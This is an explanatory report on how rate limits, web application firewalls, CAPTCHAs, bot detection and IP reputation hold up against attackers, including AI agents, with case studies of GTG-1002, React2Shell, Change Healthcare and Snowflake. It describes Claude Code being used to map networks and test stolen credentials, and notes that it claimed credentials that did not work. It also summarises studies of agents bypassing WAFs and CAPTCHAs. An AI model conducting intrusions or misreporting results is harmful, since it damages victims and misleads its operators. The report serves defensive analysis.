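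Gegenhuber and colleagues helped retest the service and confirmed that the countermeasures were working by early October 2025. They do not report a test with thousands of accounts, which a determined attacker would probably use to try to get around a per-account limit.

### Why internal services have fewer limits

WhatsApp's lookup lacked an effective rate limit even though billions of people could use it, and services inside a company often have even less protection. The NIST publication *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) explains why. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Companies usually put a gateway that checks logins and applies rate limits in front of the APIs that outsiders use. Internal programs often call one another directly, so the gateway never counts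 their requests.

Companies also have practical reasons not to rate-limit internal traffic. At the engineering firm, the backup program reads a huge number of files every night, and monitoring software may contact every machine once a minute. A limit strict enough to slow an intruder could stop both, so the firm would have to exempt them. An attacker who steals the backup program's credential would then be exempt too.

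Chandramouli and Butcher nevertheless recommend rate limits for all callers, including internal ones. One reason is that, in most organisations, a developer can accidentally overload an internal service much more easily than an outsider can do it deliberately. They class limits on all callers as a basic protection, and limits aimed at enumeration as an advanced one that companies should adopt according to their risks. They give no figures on how many companies use either.

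AI agents benefit from this gap because they usually start with little knowledge of the network. An agent has to find out which machines respond, what services they run, which files it can read and where a stolen password works. It learns most of this by sending requests and reading the replies. Human attackers explore the same way, but they get tired and can't read hundreds of replies in a few minutes.

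### Request rates in the GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes this kind of exploration in real networks. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. It calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

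In one of the successful intrusions, Claude mapped the network across several ranges of addresses and found databases and other valuable systems. Against other targets, it catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints (the addresses at which a service takes requests). It also collected credentials and tested them on internal APIs, databases and logging systems to see what each one gave access to. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to get from the first scan to a foothold, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database.

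At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests at a rate of "multiple operations per second". It is hard to estimate the traffic on a victim's network from this figure, because Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, and one operation by Claude might start a scanner that sends thousands of messages. The attackers also worked on several targets at once, so the rate for any one of them could have been lower. The report does not describe the victims' rate limits either, so the effect of a limit on this campaign can only be estimated.

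An agent that sends five requests a second to one company's network for four hours sends 72,000 in total. Chandramouli and Butcher give 100 requests a minute and 10,000 a day as examples of rate limits. If the company counted all of the agent's requests together, the same work would take 12 hours under the first limit and about a week under the second. But each service usually keeps its own count. If the agent divided its requests evenly among 300 services, each would receive 240 in four hours, or one a minute, which is below both limits. To slow such an agent, the company would have to add up each caller's requests across the whole network.

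A limit based on a combined count could have interrupted the intruders as they mapped the networks and tested credentials. It might also have exposed them, since an ordinary user has no reason to contact hundreds of services in an afternoon. Anthropic's experience supports this to some extent, because the attack's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

A rate limit would probably have missed the most damaging steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found a flaw that let it send requests through the victim's own server. Exploiting a flaw like that can take only a few requests, and internal services would count them as coming from the server. Logging in to a database with a working credential takes one request, and so does creating an extra account for later use.

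### Searching and using

Rate limits therefore affect searching much more than they affect the use of what the search finds. The table applies an example limit of 100 requests a minute per caller to every task except the first, which uses the WhatsApp token bucket.

| Task | Requests needed | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerating WhatsApp's users | 63.17 billion lookups | 577 years with five accounts |
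| Trying 100 passwords on 2,000 accounts | 200,000 logins | 33 hours from one address |
| Checking 500 internal services once each | 500 | About 5 minutes, if one count covers them all |
| Copying a million database records, at most 1,000 per request | 1,000 | About 10 minutes |
| Logging in with a stolen password | 1 | None |
| Using one working exploit | A few | None |

Account lockout also limits password guessing by separately capping the attempts on each account. In the database example, the limit on records per request matters more than the limit on requests, because without a cap on records an attacker might copy the whole table with a single query.

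Most intrusions involve both kinds of task, so the effect of a limit depends on how much searching the attacker has to do. GTG-1002's agents had to do a lot, partly because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and someone had to check them. A more capable agent might read a list of servers in the company's documentation instead of scanning for them, just as the Vienna team worked out which Austrian numbers to skip. Progress in AI could therefore make rate limits less effective even if companies don't change them.

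A test with a deadline, such as the Fudan team's two hours, can overstate the effect of a rate limit. If the limit added 90 minutes of waiting to an attack that normally takes one hour, the agent would fail the two-hour test every time. A real attacker could let the agent run for two and a half hours, and would succeed unless someone noticed in the meantime.

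## Web application firewalls during the React2Shell attacks

A rate limit barely affects an attacker who needs only one request, but a web application firewall (WAF) may still stop that attacker because it inspects the contents of each request. In December 2025, the largest WAF operators had to defend against attacks on a flaw called React2Shell at the same time, and several published detailed accounts.

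### The flaw and the first rules

React is Meta's free library for building websites, and Next.js is Vercel's popular framework built on it. The security researcher Lachlan Davidson found that recent versions didn't properly check one kind of incoming data, so a stranger could run commands on the server by sending a single specially built request, without logging in. Davidson's research partner, who writes as Sylvie on sylvie.fyi, scanned 4 million domains and found Next.js on about 80,000 of them (2%), though only newer versions had the flaw.

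Davidson reported the React2Shell vulnerability to Meta on 29 November, according to the timeline in *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF* by maple3142 and Ginoah. React and Vercel announced it on 3 December and released a patch the same day.

Vercel privately warned AWS, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others about the vulnerability before it was announced. According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, every major platform had defences in place by the time of the announcement, though Vercel doesn't describe Google's. Cloudflare set its new rules to block attacks for both free and paying customers, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. AWS added protection to the rules it manages for customers, according to a statement in Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability*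 (2025). Vercel protected every site it hosted at no charge, but warned in *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* that customers should not rely on the WAF for full protection.

Attacks began within hours, and AWS linked some to Chinese groups. Techzine describes one attacker who sent 116 requests in 52 minutes while debugging an exploit. That is about two a minute, far too few to trigger a limit of 100 a minute.

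### How a WAF decides

A WAF checks each request against a list of rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical rule specifies a part of the request, a comparison, a value and an action. For example, a rule might block any request whose search field contains a command to delete a database table. A pattern that identifies a known attack is called a signature. The early React2Shell rules checked for a short piece of text that the known exploit needed.

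Many WAFs use the Core Rule Set, a free collection of signatures from OWASP, a web-security nonprofit. In its usual mode, each matching rule adds points to a request's anomaly score, and the WAF blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. By default, a critical match adds five points and the threshold is five, so one critical match is enough to block a request. If the WAF keeps blocking real customers, the operator can raise the threshold to ten, but then a single critical match no longer blocks a request. The operator also chooses a "paranoia level". Higher levels apply more rules, which catch more attacks but also block more innocent requests. Some WAFs add machine learning to spot attacks that match no signature.

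A WAF must parse a request, splitting the raw text into fields, before it can apply any rules. The application behind it then parses the same text again, usually with different software, and may interpret rarely used features or malformed input differently. If the WAF stops reading a form halfway through but the application reads all of it, the second half goes unchecked, and an attacker can put an attack there without disguising it. Hacktron, a security company, argues that general-purpose WAFs almost always have such gaps because they lack exact information about how each application reads a request.

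The operator also has to decide whether to block requests the WAF can't parse. Blocking them may turn away real visitors, but letting them through gives attackers a way past the WAF. Hacktron found that Vercel's WAF at first let such requests through and later blocked them.

### Bypasses within a day

Davidson and Sylvie tried their exploit on companies that pay researchers to report flaws. Cloudflare's WAF blocked it, and they spent about ten hours trying unsuccessfully to rewrite it so that it would get through. They then got past the WAF on the day of the announcement by using a difference in size limits, and told Cloudflare that night. By default, the WAF analysed only the first 128 KB of a request, whereas Next.js accepted up to 1 MB.

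They had a large advantage because they already knew the flaw well. Everyone else had to work it out, and the first working public exploit appeared after about 30 hours, according to Davidson's site, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Sylvie thinks it would have taken longer if AWS had not published its WAF rules. People who worked alongside the exploit's author said the rules had given them a big clue.

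Cloudflare's exploit rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Many of these may have come from defenders, because the most common labels in the requests included the names of scanners that security teams use to check their own exposure. About 99% of the matched requests were 66.5 KB or smaller, so the old 128 KB limit was large enough for nearly all of them. These figures don't measure how many attacks the rules missed.

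The attacks also lasted a long time. CyberScoop reports that the security company GreyNoise had recorded more than 8.1 million attempts and was still seeing 300,000 to 400,000 a day after a late-December peak. By then, nearly 200 working exploits were public.

### Vercel pays for bypasses

On 5 December Vercel offered $50,000 for each new technique that got past its web application firewall. 116 researchers sent 156 reports, of which Vercel accepted 38 as valid. Vercel says it paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques. Sylvie counts 23 techniques, which would come to $1.15 million.

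Vercel updated the WAF 20 times in the first 48 hours, and its average response time to reports fell from two hours to 30 minutes. Hacktron's team, which found five bypasses, saw the WAF eventually stop splitting the form into fields and instead search the whole raw request for text characteristic of the attack. This closed the gap between the two ways of reading a form, but Hacktron expected it to reduce speed somewhat and perhaps block more legitimate requests.

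Twenty bypasses for a single, well-understood flaw is a poor result for a filter that had its operator's full attention. Vercel also had an easier job than most WAF operators because the sites it hosts run on similar software. A company with a general-purpose WAF and an unusual application would probably have more gaps and take longer to close them.

Vercel nevertheless judges its WAF highly effective. The WAF blocked more than 6 million attempts on sites running vulnerable versions, including 2.3 million in one day. Vercel also added a second defence inside the application, which stops the exploit from running code and records each attempt. These records are better evidence than a count of blocked requests because they can reveal attacks that got past the WAF. But Vercel doesn't publish how many did, and the second defence covers only 96% of its traffic. Vercel also seems to have added it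 late, since Sylvie found on 4 December that the exploit worked on a Vercel-hosted site once past the WAF, so the records may miss the first days of the attacks.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare began raising its limit from 128 KB to 1 MB to match Next.js. During the gradual rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules couldn't handle the new limit. They switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds, which triggered an old bug in one version of Cloudflare's software and caused the outage on 5 December. For about 25 minutes, affected sites, which accounted for 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carried, returned almost nothing but errors (Cloudflare, 2025).

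The outage affected only customers on the older software who had turned on Cloudflare's managed WAF rules. Those rules caused them to lose service even if they didn't use React. Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, and it made preventing such failures its top priority (Cloudflare, 2025). Under one planned change, some systems will respond to a corrupt configuration file by using an earlier configuration or letting traffic pass without a score, instead of dropping it. That would keep websites running, but a WAF that passes traffic unscored also lets attacks through.

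### The WAFFLED study

Akhavani and colleagues had already searched systematically for parsing gaps. They tested five WAFs (Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor, AWS and ModSecurity, a free WAF) with default settings, in front of popular web frameworks. Their program started with simple attacks that every WAF blocked, then altered the structure around the attack text while leaving the text itself unchanged. It did this in 373,670 requests across three common data formats.

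A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the WAF and the framework behind it could still read the attack. This test is sensible because WAFs often let through malformed requests that no application can use, and counting those could have made more than half of the altered requests look successful. Akhavani and colleagues also removed changes that did not affect the result. This left 1,207 unique bypasses, of which 557 used JSON, 351 used multipart forms and 299 used XML.

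The study's detailed results show no successful bypass of AWS, although its summary lists AWS among the bypassed products. The gaps are therefore avoidable, at least for the formats AWS supports. The researchers also built a tool that enforces the official format rules before a request reaches the WAF. It rejected 55 of 63 sample bypasses and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and ModSecurity all acknowledged the problems, so they have probably closed some of the gaps since the 2024 tests.

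Akhavani and colleagues report that more than 90% of websites accepted two form formats interchangeably, which would let an attacker switch to a format the WAF parses badly. But they started with only 100 sites and excluded about half. They looked at password-reset pages and sent no attacks, so they didn't check whether the sites had a WAF or a flaw to exploit, and the share of websites that an attacker could break into this way is unknown.

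### AI attackers with and without a WAF

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 17 tasks, each with one vulnerable web application and no WAF. Three more tasks put a simple, known flaw behind one of three free WAFs (ModSecurity, Naxsi or Coraza). The models had up to five attempts at each task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten newer models on the same set.

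*BACGUARD* (2026) comes closest to testing one target with the WAF on and off. It studied defences against users who reach data or functions they shouldn't, using five attack scenarios, repeated 30 times each, on VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable application.

| Attacker | Success without a WAF | Success with a WAF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, best of seven models in 2025 | 7 of 17 tasks | 0 of 3 different tasks |
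| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best of ten models in 2026 | 10 of 17 tasks | 1 of 3 different tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 of 17 tasks | 1 of 3 different tasks |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 6 of 17 tasks | 1 of 3 different tasks |
| Five fixed attacks on VAmPI | 98% of 150 runs | 60% of 150 runs |

In the 2026 results for models, the table of scores shows three models with one success each against a WAF, but the text beneath it states that no model succeeded. The overall scores add up only if those successes are counted, so the mistake is probably in the text.

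Three tasks are too few to measure the effect of a WAF. A model that solves 41% of tasks would fail three in a row about one time in five even if the WAF did nothing. Still, the 2025 models all failed even though the flaws behind the WAFs were simple, which suggests that the WAFs made a difference. The researchers could have settled this by repeating the same three tasks without the WAFs.

On VAmPI, ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set cut the attacks' success rate by 38 percentage points. But the attacks followed fixed scenarios, whereas an AI agent could change its approach after each refusal. The WAF also blocked 25% of harmless requests. A company would find that hard to accept, but nobody would notice the problem on a test network without ordinary users, so its builder could make the WAF unrealistically strict.

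*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) tested ten WAF configurations with 240,000 SQL injection attacks written by language models. The best overall system, based on GPT-4o, got 22.73% of its attacks through. The systems reached top bypass rates of 92.49% and 80.48% against two WAFs based on machine learning, but only 0% to 5.70% against ModSecurity and Coraza.

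Repeated attempts can make a bypass likely even when each one has a low chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, an attacker would have a 69% chance of getting at least one through in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a rule that blocks one version often blocks similar ones. Each failure also leaves a record that could lead the company to block the attacker.

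Attackers can hide their failed attempts from the victim by practising elsewhere, as with offline password guessing. The ModSecurity and Coraza firewalls are free to download, and Sylvie tested the Cloudflare bypass on a free site set up for the purpose. Hacktron tried this kind of practice with Gemini 2.5 Pro after the bounty ended. The model did poorly when it had only an example attack and no way to test its attempts. When Hacktron gave it the source code of a reconstructed WAF and a way to send requests through that WAF, the model found every bypass the team had found by hand.

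*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026), a study of five AI penetration-testing systems, reports that the systems generally found only about half of the target flaws themselves, but exploited up to 90% when given accurate information about them. A WAF that blocks exploratory requests could therefore also slow an agent by interfering with reconnaissance, the stage at which these systems were weakest.

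None of these tests covers a frontier model released in 2026. Liu and colleagues at Fudan ran the newer GPT-5.5 on the web tasks in AgentCyberRange, but they mention no WAF in front of them. Current models would probably do better than those in the table, because finding a difference between two parsers takes skills like those the Astra models showed on Zero Energy.

### Where a WAF helps and where it doesn't

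Suppose the engineering firm's website runs a vulnerable version of Next.js and its staff need three days to test and install the patch. If the site has no WAF, anyone with a working exploit can take over the server during those three days. A WAF would block most copied exploits, so an attacker would have to find a bypass that the operator hasn't yet closed. This protection is most useful against mass scanning, because a criminal trying thousands of sites can move on to one without a WAF. It is less useful against an attacker who wants that particular firm, or an AI agent that can cheaply spend days looking for a bypass.

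The rules can remain useful after the emergency. Some of the earlier rules already covered more React and Next.js flaws disclosed in May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). Cloudflare still urged customers to update immediately.

A WAF also inspects only the traffic that passes through it. If the web server accepts direct connections from the internet, an attacker who finds its address can bypass the WAF. An intruder already inside the network may be able to do the same.

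Other attacks get through the WAF because they look like normal requests. For example, a customer might change the invoice number in a web address and see another customer's invoice. The mistake is in the site's logic, and a general-purpose WAF has no record of who owns which invoice. The attacks on VAmPI exploited access-control flaws, which helps explain why most of them still worked.

A login with a stolen password looks normal too. In the access-broker figures Microsoft published, a WAF's signatures could have helped mainly with the 17% of break-ins that used software flaws, and only where the flaw was in a website or another service behind the WAF.

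## CAPTCHAs, bot detection and IP reputation against AI agents

A website can try to tell whether a person or a program sent a request, even when the request contains nothing a WAF would block. It can use CAPTCHAs, IP reputation and bot detection, which looks for signs of automation in the connection, the browser and the visitor's behaviour.

### The reCAPTCHA experiments at ETH Zurich

Google's reCAPTCHA v2 is the "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which sometimes leads to a grid of street photographs. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) built a bot around a small image-recognition model. They trained the model on about 14,000 labelled pictures and ran the bot on Google's demonstration page.

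The bot passed all 100 runs when it used a new internet address for each. Earlier bots had solved 68% to 71%. The model identified only 82% of test pictures correctly, and the bot skipped some objects it had not learned. Google responded to a skip or a mistake with another challenge, and the bot kept going until it passed.

When the bot kept the same IP address, it passed about 20 runs. After that, Google kept serving new puzzles without letting it through, and the researchers stopped at about 200 puzzles.

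| Setup, with a new address for each run | Median challenges before passing |
|---|---|
| No mouse movement | 13 |
| Simulated mouse movement | 5 to 7 |
| Simulated mouse movement, plus a real user's browsing history and cookies | 2 |
| A person, with the same history and cookies | 2 |

The bot used the same image model throughout, so factors other than the pictures caused the drop from 13 challenges to 2. The bot needed 2.71 challenges on average and the person needed 3.50, but the difference could be due to chance, and the comparison included only one person.

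A browsing history may also be easy to fake. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2 users, notes that a program could create at least 63,000 valid cookies a day from one IP address.

### How well AI agents solve newer puzzles

An AI agent that can see a web page and control a mouse can attempt a CAPTCHA without a model built for that kind of puzzle. Agents did badly at first. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the best agents' success rate was 53.3 percentage points below that of people.

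In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between people and models on 4,000 puzzles of the same 20 types. Two people solved 94.1% of them, and three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model solved only 11.4%, mainly because it rarely pressed the submit button. After training on similar puzzles, it solved 71.7%, slightly more than the best commercial model. Given five attempts at each puzzle, a slightly earlier version of the trained model solved 86%.

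*HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight agents on ten other types of puzzle, then made the conditions harder. The table shows the success rates of the three strongest agents.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Distracting content around the puzzle | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions of five types | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
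| Checks on the actions too, for eight types | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

In the last condition, a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags were a plausible way to solve the puzzle. Without that check, Opus 4.6 had solved 88.0% of the same eight puzzle types. This condition is the closest to real bot detection, although Song and colleagues wrote their own rules rather than trying to reproduce a commercial system.

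Designers can also make puzzles that target agents' weaknesses. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) tested six models on one such set, and the best, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. The agents often looked at the right part of the page but chose the wrong action, such as pressing Submit when they should have dragged an object. If each attempt had an independent 5.9% chance, an agent would need 12 attempts for an even chance of passing, and a site could easily notice that many failures.

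The protection may not last, because training largely fixed a similar weakness in the small model Zhang and colleagues tested. The Astra models that beat Zero Energy would probably score higher, but none of these tests included them.

Older puzzles offer little protection. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested a solver that combined a fast image model with a slower vision-language model on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page. It passed all 100 sessions from a single home connection, without stored cookies, and took a median of 17 seconds per puzzle. The ETH Zurich bot had got stuck on the same page after about 20 runs from one address. Salman and Bicakci attribute the difference to their solver leaving no traces of browser-automation software, but the two studies were also two years apart and used different browsers and connections.

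The study also simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA operator altered its pictures every month to confuse the image model. In some months the model's accuracy on them fell almost to zero, but retraining brought it back to between 60% and 64% on average.

### What bot detection measures

Suppose a program tries the accountant's stolen password on the engineering firm's login page. The site receives the program's internet address and can look up who owns that address. Staff normally connect from the office, home broadband or a mobile network, so a login from a rented server in a data centre stands out.

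Sites can also fingerprint the connection. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies between programs. A script that identifies itself as Chrome but sends another program's list is probably not Chrome. Timing can reveal a proxy, because some replies come from the proxy itself and others take longer because they come from the attacker's computer behind it. Proxy operators can disguise this delay, though.

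Once the page loads, its code can read browser details such as screen size and look for traces of automation software. It can also record behaviour such as mouse movements, typing speed and the order in which the visitor opens pages. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 turns such observations into a risk score without showing a puzzle, and the site's owner decides how to treat a low score.

Some automated visitors are welcome, such as an AI assistant that an accountant asks to download invoices from a supplier's website. The assistant's operator can publish a public key and have the assistant sign each request with the matching private key, which lets the supplier confirm who runs it. Signatures help a site admit known agents, but attackers can leave their requests unsigned, so the site still needs other signals to recognise unsigned automated requests.

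Another option is for declared agents to pay for access. Feisty Duck, a security publisher, describes a standard from Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for such payments. Amazon's WAF now supports the standard.

### How an address gets its reputation

An IP reputation service collects reports of attacks, spam and scanning from many networks. It records the IP addresses involved, who owns each one, and whether a VPN or proxy service uses it. A 2026 study by IPinfo, which sells address data, and AbuseIPDB, which collects abuse reports, covered more than 260 million addresses and found that residential proxies had used at least 94 million of them.

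A bad reputation score helps a site only if the attacker is still using the IP address when the site receives the score. Residential proxies, which Midnight Blizzard used against Microsoft, make that unlikely. They send traffic through devices in people's homes, such as phones running an app whose developer is paid to include proxy code, or TV boxes sold with the code installed. Sundvall and Brunsdon, writing for the security company Infoblox, point out that a site can tell when a visitor is using a commercial VPN, even if it can't identify the visitor. Traffic from a residential proxy, however, looks like an ordinary customer's.

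GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* analysed 4 billion sessions of internet attack traffic over the 90 days ending in February 2026. Home connections made up 39% of the addresses, and 78% of those home addresses appeared in only one or two sessions. By the time a reputation service lists such an address, the attacker has probably moved on. But these figures have a large margin of error. When GreyNoise checked its classification against another company's data, 38% of the supposed home addresses turned out to be servers or scanners. An address that GreyNoise saw only once may also have attacked networks that GreyNoise doesn't monitor.

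Lumen, a US network operator, sees nearly 20 million IP addresses a day in the malicious proxy networks it tracks. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that a company that tracks proxies of all kinds counted 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. Many home IP addresses change regularly, so the number of devices is probably much lower.

Attackers can check reputation scores too. Lumen found a credit card fraudster whose software looked up each proxy address with a scoring service and discarded those with a bad record. The fraudster also chose addresses in particular US states, which would help get past location-based rules.

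Stricter blocking would catch more proxies, but it would also turn away the devices' owners, most of whom don't know about the proxy. If someone's phone runs proxy code on a café's Wi-Fi, blocking the café's IP address affects every customer using the Wi-Fi.

Companies that monitor this traffic disagree about how much a residential IP address helps an attacker. Lumen says residential proxies largely get past reputation blocking, location rules and limits on password guessing. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports Cloudflare's view that a residential address is less decisive than proxy sellers claim, because bot detection uses many other signals. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this view because it sells bot detection, but the ETH Zurich results partly support it. Changing addresses kept that bot from getting stuck, but it still faced a median of 13 challenges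 until it behaved more like a person.

### Google's action against IPIDEA

In January 2026 Google tried to reduce the supply of residential proxies by disrupting IPIDEA, a China-based company that ran one of the largest residential proxy networks. Google used legal action to take down domains that controlled the network's devices (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 28 January 2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week that month, Google saw more than 550 hacking groups use IPIDEA's addresses, some of them for password spraying.

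Lumen saw an average of about 8.5 million devices a day connecting to IPIDEA's servers before Google disrupted the network and about 5 million afterwards, a cut of roughly 40%, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. In a later report, Lumen put the lasting reduction at 25% and found that IPIDEA had been working again within hours. By early July the network was larger than before the disruption, with close to 10 million addresses a day.

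Google acted against a second network, NetNut, in July. It estimated that NetNut controlled at least 2 million devices. In one week of June, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using the network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) acknowledges that networks that lose devices start buying capacity from their competitors. Lumen had seen such links between IPIDEA and at least four other large services, and thinks the links helped IPIDEA recover.

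Even a lasting cut of 40% would hardly affect one attacker. In the earlier example, an attacker made 6,000 password guesses against the engineering firm's 2,000 accounts. If the firm blocked each address after five failures, the attacker would need about 1,200 addresses. IPIDEA still had 5 million after Google's action, more than 4,000 times as many.

### An intrusion spread over 11 cloud addresses

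Addresses other than home ones can also be awkward to block. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that the security company Sysdig recorded. The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a web-based tool for running Python code, and found two credentials for Amazon's cloud. The attacker used them to get a stored login key for a gateway server, then copied an internal database through that server in less than two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the article's timeline covers about 69 minutes.

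While fetching the login key, the attacker made 12 requests from 11 IP addresses in 22 seconds. The requests went through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers. No address made more than two requests, so a cap per address would have had little effect. Blocking the addresses by reputation would also have been awkward, because many legitimate programs use the same service. The requests used two credentials, so a count per credential would have shown at least six requests on one of them.

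Clark gives four reasons for thinking that an AI agent chose the commands after the break-in:

1. The attacker copied tables that would suit a typical AI application, although nothing on the gateway server identified the database. One of the table names didn't fit the application the others resembled.
2. A planning note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among commands that arrived every ten seconds or so from six addresses.
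3. The commands put markers between results, kept the output short and discarded error messages, which makes the output easier for a model to read.
4. The attacker took values from one result, such as a password in a file, and used them in later commands.

The attacker had listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one, which weakens the first reason. The names could have come from that list, although a program would still have had to read it and choose quickly. Clark accepts that a well-written script could share some of these features and bases the conclusion on their combination. An agent seems the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from the commands. Whoever launched the attack may also have set up the Cloudflare routing in advance, so we can't conclude from this case that an agent decided to spread its traffic.

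A rule that accepted the credentials only from the company's own servers could have stopped the 12 requests. Amazon would have refused them because they came from Cloudflare's addresses, regardless of those addresses' reputation. The attacker could have tried again from the compromised marimo server, but the company could have monitored and disconnected that machine.

### What these controls cost an attacker

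For most attackers, CAPTCHAs and IP reputation make each attempt slower or more expensive. Salman and Bicakci cite an earlier AI solver that cost $2.40 per 100 puzzles. If the engineering firm showed a puzzle before every login, the 6,000 guesses would cost about $144 at that price. At 17 seconds each, they would take about 28 hours in one browser, or less than three hours in ten browsers at once. The attacker would also have to pay for IP addresses, but Lumen describes the large proxy services as extremely cheap.

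Like a WAF, these controls therefore work best against mass attacks. They hardly affect an attacker who already has a working password and needs to pass only one CAPTCHA from one plausible IP address.

Accounts can be a more serious obstacle where attackers have to create them, as on WhatsApp. A service can give new accounts few privileges and close any that are misused, so the attacker loses the account's history as well as the money spent on it. This doesn't protect the engineering firm's login page, because attackers there try to use accounts that already belong to employees.

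CAPTCHAs and browser checks also protect only the pages where a site uses them. Programs that call a cloud service with a machine credential don't load a web page or move a mouse, so the Sysdig intruder faced no CAPTCHA when fetching the login key.

No study cited here measures how often an AI attacker breaks into a company with and without these controls. In the ETH Zurich experiments, a bot with one IP address soon got stuck, while the same bot with changing addresses passed every time. Bot detection therefore probably stops a lot of careless automation, including agents run from a single rented server with standard tools. It hinders attackers much less if they prepare suitable addresses and an ordinary browser. Capable agents may also make that preparation easier, since they can recognise a block page and look for another way in, where a simple script would just fail.

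## Change Healthcare and Snowflake, two breaches through accounts without multi-factor authentication

If a login page requires only a password, an attacker who has it hardly needs fresh IP addresses or a CAPTCHA solver. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords for accounts without multi-factor authentication to get into Change Healthcare, a US payments company, and into the data of about 165 customers of the cloud company Snowflake. Both cases are well documented because the Change Healthcare breach led to hearings in Congress and the Snowflake breach led to a guilty plea.

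### Nine days inside Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between US doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought it in October 2022, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth data breach caused by lack of multifactor authentication, CEO says*.

On 12 February 2024 criminals used a stolen login to enter a Citrix portal that gave remote access to desktops at Change. UnitedHealth's chief executive told a House subcommittee that the portal did not have MFA (Witty, 2024, *Examining the Change Healthcare Cyberattack*). The intruders moved from there to other systems and copied data. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reports that nobody detected this for more than a week. On 21 February the intruders encrypted Change's systems with ransomware.

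UnitedHealth did not yet know how the attackers had entered, so it cut all connections to Change's data centres. Witty said the ransomware never spread to the rest of the group, but the shutdown was very disruptive. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the service could process claims again, but payment processing was still at about 86% of its earlier level when Witty testified on 1 May.

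The Change Healthcare breach affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population. PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* reports this as the final total on the US health department's list of breaches.

UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. According to NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack*, the ransomware group, BlackCat, kept the money without paying the affiliate behind the attack, and the stolen data remained in criminal hands. A second group, RansomHub, then tried to extort the company again. UnitedHealth also replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt Change's data centre network.

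By 26 April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers through early payments and interest-free loans. The total is therefore a better indication of the disruption than of the company's own losses.

### Old passwords for Snowflake accounts

Snowflake stores and analyses large amounts of data for other companies. At the end of 2023, criminals learned that many of those companies kept sensitive customer data behind only a username and password, according to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024). The criminals searched darknet markets for stolen Snowflake logins and began copying the data.

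Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated the thefts and reported in June 2024 that they had affected about 165 organisations. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that infostealers, malware that copies saved logins, took the passwords from machines that Snowflake did not own. Some belonged to contractors. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that the oldest stolen passwords dated from November 2020 and still worked in 2024.

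At least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had credentials that were already known to have been exposed, according to the Mandiant report as quoted by TechTarget. The customers could have prevented many of the thefts by checking for leaked passwords and changing them.

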